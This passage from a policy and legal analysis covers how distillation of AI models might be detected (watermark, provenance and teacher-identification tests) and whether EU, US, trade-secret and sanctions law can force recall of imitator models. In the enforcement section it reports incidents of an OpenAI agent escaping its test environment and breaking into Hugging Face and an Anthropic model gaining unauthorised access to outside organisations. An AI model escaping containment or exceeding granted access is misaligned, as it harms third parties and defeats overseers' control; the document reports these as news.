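| Saved copies of the answers the maker received | 1%, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1%, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Only new answers from the same teacher | 5%, p below 10⁻⁵ | About 10%, p below 10⁻⁵ |

A developer that has linked accounts to a maker and kept the answers those accounts received can therefore detect much smaller amounts of copying. It loses that advantage if the maker bought its transcripts from a vendor, because the developer then doesn't know which of its answers to use.

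The same experiments show that a flawed test can falsely implicate a model. The prompts in the API test contained marked text, which a student can repeat in its answers. When Sander and colleagues counted tokens whose window had already appeared in the prompt, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ for students that had not been trained on marked text. When they excluded those tokens, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give for such students. A court should therefore ask how a test performs on models that were not trained on marked text before relying on a small p-value.

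### Watermark tests in 2026

The 2024 method works poorly through an API when the watermark uses a longer window, because a given sequence of three tokens recurs less often than a single token. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Watermark Basins* on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the 2024 method detected 29 per cent of the students when the window was one token long and 1.3 per cent when it was three. Their own test detected 79 and 45 per cent respectively.

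The new test doesn't count tokens. The tester collects about a million tokens of the suspect's text, gives them to a small, fixed model and computes how that model's weights would have to change to make the text more likely. The tester does the same with text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys, and subtracts the changes that text from unmarked models also produces. If the suspect learned from marked text, its remaining change should resemble the real key's more closely than the decoys'. The p-value depends only on the ranking:

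p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) ÷ 1,000

If the suspect model never learned from text with the real key, each of the 1,000 keys is equally likely to rank first. The false-positive rate is therefore known in advance, which is a considerable advantage in a legal dispute. With 999 decoys, however, the p-value can never be below 0.001.

Some of the conditions were favourable to detection, because each student learned mathematics from a single teacher and, in the main experiment, all of its fine-tuning data carried the mark. In a separate experiment with a three-token window, detection was no better than chance when a tenth or less of the data was marked, and exceeded 90 per cent only when at least three quarters was marked.

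The tester also has to ask about the subject the model was trained on, so a negative result clears a model only for the subject tested. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test detected 83 per cent of a group of student models trained on mathematics when it used questions from their training collection, but only 4 per cent when it used programming questions and 1 per cent when it used general chat.

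Later training can also hide the mark. Reinforcement learning left almost every student detectable, but further fine-tuning on unmarked text hid most of them from the API test. A test that used the weights still caught at least 82 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but it relied on the exact answers the students trained on. A developer would have those answers only if it had kept them and knew which ones the student's maker used.

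Other researchers are designing marks to survive distillation. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the student to choose the words that will be easiest to detect after training, and report stronger detection with little loss of quality. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers teachers that only score a student's answers, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek. The teacher can tilt its scores towards certain answer formats and solution strategies, which the student then adopts. The mark was still detectable after further training, though a deliberate attempt to remove it was more effective.

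### What Claude's watermark could prove

Some frontier developers now have a separate reason to mark their text, because the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, marking starts with models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, and older models are to follow.

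SynthID watermarks can pass from a model's outputs to student models trained on them. *TextSeal* (2026) found this with access to the students' weights. Chang and colleagues tested 50 students through an API and detected the watermark in 78 per cent of them, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and with a three-token window. Nobody is known to have published a similar test of Claude's watermark.

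The watermark came too late for the disputes described earlier. The campaigns that Anthropic counted in its two reports took place before August 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Code is a large part of what the alleged distillers wanted, but Anthropic says it generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because a program often breaks if the model picks a different word.

Even a clear trace of the watermark in a future imitator would show only that the student learned from Claude's text. It wouldn't show who collected the text or whether they had permission, because the watermark doesn't identify the customer. A model whose maker used a public dataset of Claude's answers could also test positive. The ranking test also needs text that the teacher wrote under the decoy keys, so if the teacher is a closed model, its developer has to cooperate. A regulator would have to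 either rely on the accuser's result or have a neutral laboratory run the test with Anthropic's help.

### Tests for shared weights

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that watermark tests work only if the developer of the original model marked its outputs before release. Other tests need no preparation, but several of the best known look for shared weights, which a model trained only on another's outputs doesn't have.

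In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) present a test for finding fine-tuned and otherwise customised copies of a model. They send the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and record how often both choose the same next token. They then measure the suspect's agreement with a set of unrelated control models. The test identifies the suspect as derived from the possible parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect does with any of the controls.

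They ran the test on over 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, it identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. Its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of control models. With four controls picked at random from the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of the positive results were correct. Two medical models may agree often because both learned from medical texts, and comparing them with a general-purpose control won't reveal that. Using more prompts identified more of the derived models but also flagged more models that were merely similar.

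*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that produces a short list of released base models, which should include every true ancestor of the model being tested, at a chosen level of confidence.

Shared-weights tests could help with hybrid students. If the company that trained the Lyon insurer's model built it on Qwen, such a test might reveal that, and the Commission could then work out whether the company counts as a downstream modifier. The test would not identify the American teacher, and a negative result would not rule out distillation.

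### Tests that try to identify the teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a "student" model's writing could reveal which "teacher" model's outputs it was trained on. They trained small GPT-2 students, each on answers from one of five open models, on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Comparing the wording of student and teacher was barely better than guessing. A classifier using grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective, a noun and a preposition, identified the right teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The method always picks one of the five, so it would name a teacher even for a model that had none.

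Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

score = ℓ_reference − ℓ_student

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token on that teacher's answers. A positive score means that the student predicts the answers better than its earlier version did. The comparison matters because some text is easy for every model to predict. The tester needs the student's token probabilities, which anyone can compute if the weights are public.

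The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven released models known to have learned from it. But a regulator usually doesn't know whether any of the candidates is the teacher. When the method also had to decide that, it confirmed the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. These included all 12 students of two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

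To measure false alarms, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test identified another model instead. It never did when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher. When the calibration included no students of that teacher, the test identified a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students. All of these students had a teacher, so the figures don't measure how often the test would identify one for a model that had none.

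In one experiment, the correct teacher model could be identified after the student had trained on just 32 examples. This sensitivity is useful for detection but a problem for a law based on lineage, because a positive result doesn't show that much of the student's ability came from the teacher.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. When the testers had only R1's final answers, they could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the released models. Outsiders face this problem with Claude and GPT, whose full reasoning is not public. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably run the test on their own models' full reasoning, but the regulator would again depend on the accuser.

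The test's results are even harder to interpret when models may share influences. For DeepSeek-R1, the test ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, it ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest. Rawat and colleagues think o1 may have influenced all of these models, so the GPT-OSS result doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI imitated DeepSeek. They also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, and they call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so a court would probably want someone else to repeat the work.

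No published test deals well with every complication, such as a maker paraphrasing the teacher's answers, combining several teachers or using public datasets that contain many models' outputs. If a second model has rewritten the teacher's answers, Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would point to that model or to the original teacher.

### Models that give another company's name

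Users sometimes ask a chatbot what it is and get the name of a competitor's product. This is weak evidence of distillation. A language model has no separate record of its origin, and it answers this question as it does any other, by producing likely text. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, so a model can pick up the phrase even if its developer never sent a request to either.

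Instructions can also change which company a model names as its developer. The American agencies allege that MiniMax tried to use prompts to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product. If that worked, Claude would have named the wrong company without any distillation. A service that secretly forwards questions to Claude could also return Claude's name, but that would be evidence of relaying, not distillation.

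A model that correctly names its maker proves just as little, because the maker can delete competitors' names from the training data and teach the model the right answer. A wrong name may justify a closer look, especially if it appears through the maker's own API without special instructions, but it can't show whether the maker deliberately distilled another model or the name came from stray web text.

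### How many accusations would be wrong

The chance that an accused maker is guilty depends on how common imitators are among the tested models, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, 20 of which are imitators, and the test detects 90 per cent of imitators but wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models. It would flag 18 imitators and 9 of the 180 other models, so a third of the 27 accusations would be wrong.

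The probability that a flagged model is an imitator is

π × d ÷ (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of imitators among the models tested, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The table varies the example. The last row uses the rates that Chang and colleagues measured for the three-token window.

| Imitators among 200 models | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share correct |
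|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 20 | 45% | 0.1% | 9 | 0.2 | 98% |

For accusations, a low false-positive rate matters more than a high detection rate. The test in the last row misses 11 of the 20 imitators but leads to almost no false accusations. By the same formula, Nikolić and colleagues' 90 to 95 per cent might not hold for a regulator's list, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their two collections were derived from others, a much higher share than a regulator is likely to face.

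The same test is more convincing when there is already reason for suspicion. If, based on logs, there is an even chance that a maker is an imitator, a positive result from the first test in the table raises the probability to about 95 per cent. A second test would help further only if it tends to be wrong in different cases. Two tests that can both be triggered by similar training data could wrongly flag the same model.

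### Standards of proof and the maker's own records

The AI Act sets no standard for proving lineage, because it imposes no duties on a developer for training a model on a rival's outputs. A future law that did would have to set one. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, so the 67 per cent in the first example would formally be enough. Many judges would hesitate to rule against a company on that figure alone, because it describes the flagged models as a group and not the defendant's model in particular.

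EU competition law, which also allows large fines, is stricter. The Commission must present sufficiently precise and consistent evidence, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. If EU courts took the same approach to lineage, a single statistical test would probably not support a fine. Such a result could still justify asking questions, and the answers might settle the matter more easily than better statistics would.

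The first evidence to check is the training-content summary, which even open-source providers must publish. The Commission's 2025 template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, including data used for distillation, where providers must name the models on the market that generated the data. An honest summary would therefore identify the source model publicly, but a provider that had used fraudulent accounts to get the data would have to either incriminate itself or lie.

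Some makers could avoid disclosing the teacher model without lying. Transcripts from a vendor may count as third-party data, for which the template requires less detail. A maker that trained on web text may not know which models wrote parts of it. A company that fine-tuned someone else's open weights but stayed below the compute threshold for modifiers is not a provider, so it does not have to publish a summary.

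The Commission can ask for more than the summary. Providers' technical documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data, and Article 91 lets the Commission request that documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The open-source exemption doesn't protect a provider from these requests. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

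The most useful records would probably be API bills, contracts with data vendors, and the scripts that cleaned the training data. A script that replaces "Claude" with the maker's own product name would be far better evidence than a chatbot's answer about its identity. These records could also show how much of the data came from each teacher model, which current tests cannot measure reliably.

The power has a legal limit. The Commission may request information to check whether a provider meets its duties under the Act, and it must state its purpose. It could ask about a teacher model to check the accuracy of a summary or to assess systemic risk, but it would have more trouble justifying a request only to help an American developer sue a rival.

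A lineage law could shift part of the burden of proof to the maker. Once the regulator had matching logs and a positive watermark test, for example, the maker would have to produce its records or be treated as an imitator. This would stop a company from benefiting by destroying evidence. But it would be harsh on a small developer that had bought a dataset in good faith and never received records of its origin.

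## Whether a withdrawal or recall order can reach an imitator

A regulator that finds a serious danger in an imitator needs to order someone who can stop the copies in use. Under the AI Act, the order goes to the imitator's own provider, if it has one. Export controls, trade secret law and American deletion orders apply in different circumstances, but they also bind people and companies, so they stop a model only where one of those people or companies controls it.

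### What the Commission may request

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its power over models already on the market. The Commission may make three kinds of request to providers "where necessary and appropriate", according to the text as it stood on 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 93* page.

| Point | What the Commission may request | What it must find first |
|---|---|---|
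| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and representatives | Nothing stated, though presumably a breach |
| (b) | Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| (c) | Restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it | Nothing stated |

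Point (c) is the harshest of the three and has no condition of its own. On a broad reading, the Commission could request a recall whenever it thought one necessary, without evaluating the model. A provider would answer that a recall can't require less evidence than the milder measures in point (b). One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 94*, gives the provider some support by presenting withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a provider's obligations. This suggests that the Commission should be able to name an obligation the provider has broken. No court is known to have ruled on this question.

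Point (c) also isn't limited to systemic-risk models, which matters for imitators because most of them probably fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could in principle ask the maker of a small student model to withdraw it. If the student is open source, though, its maker's only duties may be to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A summary that hid the teacher would be a breach, but a court might find a recall disproportionate if correcting the summary would cure the breach.

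The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine providers that don't comply. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation that has governed these proceedings since 10 August 2026. None of these provisions lets the Commission itself switch off a model if the provider refuses to.

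Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This could work for an imitator offered only through its maker's API, because the maker can add filters. It would achieve much less for published weights, since new filters on the maker's servers don't affect anyone else's copy.

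### Definitions written for AI systems

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from deployers, the organisations that use it, or to disable it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The definition of "making available on the market", by contrast, covers both systems and models.

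A provider could argue that the Commission may restrict the supply of a model but not withdraw or recall one, because the Act defines supply for models but not withdrawal or recall. The argument is weak because it would make most of point (c) meaningless. The Commission's guidelines also list recalling a model from the market among its powers. A court would more likely apply the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall to models by analogy.

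The analogy would make a recall easier to comply with than the word suggests, because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, regardless of its result. A provider that takes down its download page, closes its API and asks every known user to delete the model has arguably carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies keep running.

The Act's definitions of importer and distributor also mention only AI systems, so a website that hosts a model's weights is not the model's distributor. Article 93 names only providers. Models used for research, development or prototyping before their release fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model, so the Commission may have no power over an unreleased imitator.

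### Enforcement since August 2026

So far, the European Commission has used its new powers to ask questions, and it is not known to have requested the withdrawal or recall of any model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough.

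Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not tell Euractiv which companies were involved.

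Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients. Citing the news agency Agence Europe, Cornelißen adds that most were companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Some of the Chinese developers accused of distillation could fit that description, but nobody has confirmed that any of them received a request. No public account of the questions mentions training on a rival's outputs.

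The clearest official statement on recall came on 11 September, when Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered a journalist's question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their instructions. He said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who takes the quotation from AFP, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier announced no recall, and his answer concerned OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models.

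*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

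Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because they happened during testing. If the research exemption protects a released model's developer whenever it is testing something, it would presumably also protect a company still testing a model trained on another developer's outputs.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice have promised

Many providers have accepted a further commitment on withdrawal in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that they can use to show compliance with the Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to continue developing, supplying or using a systemic-risk model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must take suitable measures, which include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary.

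This commitment goes further than Article 93 in that the company must act on its own assessment without waiting for a request. But the assessment and the measures both concern risks from the signatory's own model. The code contains no promise to pursue models that other companies have trained on the signatory's outputs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the code's original signatories in August 2025, and no Chinese developer was among them. The commitment therefore applied to the main alleged teachers but not to the companies accused of imitating them. A provider that has not signed has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The European Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

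### An order against the teacher, and orders against two kinds of imitator

Three hypothetical orders show where Article 93 works and where it fails. The first and third use the Lyon example. In the second, the student's maker never published the weights and instead sells access from a data centre in Frankfurt.

| Who receives the order | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's provider, in the United States | The teacher's API in the EU, and European products that forward questions to it | All imitators, and the teacher's API outside the EU |
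| The maker of the imitator in Frankfurt | The imitator's API in the EU | The teacher, and the imitator's service to customers outside the EU |
| The foreign maker of the open-weight imitator | Official downloads in the EU | Copies that users already have, copies on other websites, and versions that others have built from them |

The order binds only the American developer. It also applies only to the EU market, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it there. The developer may choose to close its API everywhere, but Article 93 doesn't require it to. If the API stays open elsewhere, a company in a third country could keep collecting the teacher's answers, use them to improve its student and release the new version in Europe.

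If the Commission is worried about that, a request under point (b) could be more useful than a withdrawal. The Commission could ask the developer to make its outputs harder to extract wherever it sells them, provided an evaluation had identified distillation as part of a systemic risk. A withdrawal could even enlarge the imitator's market, since the teacher's European customers would need a replacement and the imitator's model would be one of the closest available.

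The Frankfurt order is the easiest to enforce because the maker is the provider, holds the only copies and has a business in the EU that a fine can hurt. The Commission can demand access to the imitator, test it for the fault it found in the teacher and act on the result, without proving that the maker copied anyone. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, cyber offence is among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, so it would be relevant if the imitator gave usable help with attacks on power grids.

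The company that rents out the servers in Frankfurt would not be bound by the order, since it is not the provider. The maker would still be bound if it moved the model to servers in Asia but kept selling to Europeans. If it had also licensed the model to a few banks that run it on their own machines, a recall would require it to get those copies returned or disabled. It could do this under the licence, if the terms allowed it, or through a software key that the copies need to run. Without either, it would depend on the banks' cooperation.

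The order concerning the model in Lyon is much weaker. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers cover foreign makers too. In practice, though, a maker with no staff, customers or bank accounts in Europe can ignore a fine. Even a willing maker can do little beyond removing the files and publishing a warning. If it released the weights under Apache 2.0, it can't withdraw permission from users who keep to the terms, because that licence is irrevocable.

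If the student's maker started from open weights and stayed below the compute threshold for modifiers, the student may have no provider to whom a request could be addressed. The developer of the open weights is a provider, but only of the base model, which may never have had the dangerous skill. Requesting withdrawal of the base model would penalise its developer for someone else's training and leave the student available.

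The Commission would have the most power to act if the maker had banned use of the model in the EU, because the insurer would then count as the model's provider and the Commission could send it a request directly. The insurer controls its copy and could switch it off the same day. However, the Commission would have to send a separate request to every other European company running the model, and it has no register of them.

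Other authorities can act against the products built on a model. Article 79 of the Act lets a national market surveillance authority require an operator to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the rules, and "operator" includes deployers such as the insurer. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must suspend its use and tell the authority if it has reason to think the system presents such a risk. Software that prices life or health insurance is high-risk, so a public warning from the Commission could oblige the insurer to stop using it. But lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen notes, and an ordinary customer-service chatbot may never be subject to them.

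Websites that host weights could also help by taking them down. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company that receives a notice of illegal content must assess the notice, and risks liability if it knowingly leaves the content up. It is uncertain whether model weights become illegal content because their provider has ignored an Article 93 request. Even if they do, removing one page wouldn't affect copies held privately or shared over file-sharing networks.

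### The American withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the order in a research note cited in Hansen (2026), *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. According to the note, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, required an individual export licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens. The order took effect quickly because both models were available only as services. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

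Neither the department nor Anthropic is known to have addressed models trained on the outputs of the two withdrawn models. The letter, as the Alliance describes it, concerned access to the withdrawn models themselves. Customers kept any answers they had collected between 9 and 12 June, and the letter did not require them to delete those answers or stop training on them.

American security agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in mid-July, on Fable 5's answers. If it did, and had no other source for them, it must have collected them in the three days before the withdrawal or in about two weeks after the models returned. The withdrawal would then have shortened the time available for collection, but it could not have affected a model already training on answers from the first three days.

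Because the order was meant to control foreign access, one might expect the government to have asked about foreign imitators. But the two models had been on sale for only three days, so there may not have been any. Imitators would be much more likely to exist if a similar order covered a model that had been available for a year.

### National blocks on AI services

National authorities have blocked AI services, usually under data protection law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks increased. Although OpenAI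 had complied fully with the order, some users still got access to ChatGPT.

DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the Italian authority questioned it in January 2025, it answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, after the company did not comply with a request to remove it.

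These measures targeted an app that sent personal data to China. They did not apply to the R1 weights, which anyone in Italy or Germany could still download from Hugging Face and run without sending DeepSeek any data. That scope was reasonable for data protection authorities, because a local copy doesn't transfer data abroad. It would not be enough for a regulator worried about what the model can do, because anyone running a local copy would still have those capabilities.

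### Breach of the teacher's terms of use

The teacher's developer may have its own legal claims even if the imitator isn't dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using the service to develop competing models. A developer that can prove a breach can close the account, claim damages and ask a court to order the customer to stop using or distributing the resulting model.

The claim works only against a party to the contract, so it can't be used against a maker that bought its transcripts or against the insurer in Lyon. A developer that won an American judgment against a Chinese company would still need a Chinese court to enforce it. Chinese courts have recognised some American judgments for money, but an order to stop distributing a model would be much harder to enforce there.

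American courts might also not fully enforce the terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that developers are trying to use contracts to control material in which they probably have no copyright. In 2024, a federal court in California dismissed a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, partly because X was using state law to control copying that federal copyright law governs. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers. Its position would be weaker if it had lied to get its accounts, because the developer could then claim fraud as well as breach of the terms.

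### Recall of "infringing goods" under trade secret law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is the existing law that comes closest to providing for a recall based on copying. Under Article 12, a court can order an infringer to recall "infringing goods" from the market, destroy them or remove the quality that makes them infringing. Article 2 defines these as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A student model trained on stolen secrets could fit that definition even though it contains no copy of the teacher.

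The developer would first have to identify a secret. Information qualifies if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Weights usually qualify, but the distiller never obtained them. Ordinary answers are a poor candidate because the developer sells them to millions of customers. The hidden reasoning of Claude and GPT is the best candidate because their developers keep it from users, have invested in defences and have published evidence of its value for training.

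Next, the court would have to decide whether the maker acquired the secret unlawfully. Article 3 of the directive allows reverse engineering. Anyone may acquire information by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a publicly available product, and a distiller would say that it only tested a public service. Article 3 also covers a product lawfully in someone's possession, if that person has no valid duty to limit what they learn from it.

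It is unclear whether this condition also applies to products that are available to the public. On one reading, a ban on distillation in the terms of use makes no difference if anyone can buy access. But the directive's preamble treats reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", which favours the developer. The article may also not apply to an API, which is a service and not clearly a "product or object".

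The developer could also rely on Article 4, which treats as unlawful both unauthorised access to files containing a secret and any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. Opening thousands of accounts under false names, or writing prompts designed to make a model reveal protected reasoning, would probably count as such conduct. Asking ordinary questions from a properly registered account probably wouldn't, even if the customer later used the answers for training.

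American law has a similar tension. The federal trade secrets statute allows reverse engineering, but copying public information on a large scale may be unlawful. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to take more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. A federal appeals court held that copying on that scale could be misappropriation of the underlying database, even though no single quote was secret. The comparison with distillation is imperfect, because the quotes partly reproduced a stored database, while a student model's training data reproduces no part of the teacher's weights.

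If the developer won in Europe, the remedy could reach further than Article 93 does. Anyone who offers infringing goods, or imports or stores them for that purpose, also infringes if they knew or should have known that the secret was used unlawfully. A repository that kept hosting the student after receiving good evidence of this might therefore be liable, although a court would have to accept that freely downloadable weights are "goods", which the directive doesn't define. A claim against the insurer would be harder because it isn't selling the model. The rule on infringing goods therefore doesn't cover it, and the developer would have to show that the insurer was knowingly using the secret itself.

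A court must also weigh proportionality. Under Article 13, a person who originally had no reason to know of the infringement can ask to pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause them disproportionate harm and payment would reasonably satisfy the holder. An insurer whose claims department depended on the model would have a good case for this. The developer would then be compensated, but the model would stay in use, including for questions about power grids.

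That result suits a law that protects commercial secrets, but it makes the directive a poor tool for safety. Only the holder of the secret can apply, and it may prefer a licence fee to a recall. The directive does not cover a student distilled with permission, however dangerous it is, but might require a harmless one to be destroyed if it was distilled without permission.

### American orders to delete models

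The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models built from data they had obtained wrongly. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app that had used customers' pictures for facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms developed with them. The FTC imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over data collected from children. In 2023, it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

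These orders treat the model as a product of the original wrong, and an order against an imitator would have to do the same. The Everalbum settlement covered any model the company had developed "in whole or in part" with the data. A similar rule for distillation would apply even if a teacher's answers made up only 2 per cent of the student's training data.

But the orders are a limited precedent. All three were settlements, so no court tested whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that resisted. The orders protected consumers whose personal data a company had misused, while a developer complaining of distillation is a large business that sold the answers itself. The FTC could argue that opening false accounts is a deceptive practice, but it would have to show an injury that its consumer protection powers cover.

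A deletion requirement also binds only the company that signed the settlement. Rite Aid could direct its suppliers to delete images because it had contracts with them. The maker of an open-weight imitator has no such relationship with people who downloaded the files, so an order against it would work much like the third Article 93 order.

### Sanctions and the charge of inconsistency

Congress has been considering sanctions on companies that distil American models. Hansen's opinion piece in a student political review says that H.R. 8283, a House bill Hansen calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the secretary of state to identify foreign entities involved in extracting model capabilities without permission. The government's End-User Review Committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations that need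 a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill on 15 November 2026, so it had not become law by then.

Listing a company can make its next model harder to build, because the company could lose access to American chips and, on Hansen's account, to American AI services. Hansen concedes that a listed company could get around the restriction by opening new accounts, but considers the bill a useful first step. The bill targets what the company can obtain from the United States and, as Hansen describes it, contains nothing about recalling models the company has already released. The insurer in Lyon could still be using the student model years after its maker was listed.

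Broader sanctions could do more. If a government froze a maker's assets and barred its own citizens from dealing with it, cloud companies and repositories in that country would probably stop hosting the maker's models, which would reduce the number of official copies. The sanctions would also affect the maker's harmless models and the researchers and businesses that rely on them. China has already threatened countermeasures.

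Sanctions also depend on the US government's claim that unauthorised distillation is wrong, and Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the government has undermined that claim. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. The department argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, American security agencies published their advisory against Chinese distillation. Klaassen objects that the government defends American companies that train on other people's writing but calls it a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models.

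The government can reply that the two disputes involve different wrongs. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, while the complaint about distillation concerns false accounts, broken contracts and attempts to defeat technical protections. A person may be free to learn from a book and still commit fraud to obtain it. The agencies also have a security concern that doesn't arise with newspaper articles, because a model's answers can transfer skills that its developer tried to keep from attackers.

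This reply justifies action against companies that lied about who they were, but not against one that bought transcripts on an open market or trained on answers that users had posted online. Publishers can also point out that their own websites have terms of use and technical barriers, which AI developers have not always respected. In its filing, the Justice Department relied partly on the national interest, warning that a duty to license training material would give foreign rivals an advantage. A Chinese ministry could make the same case for its own developers.

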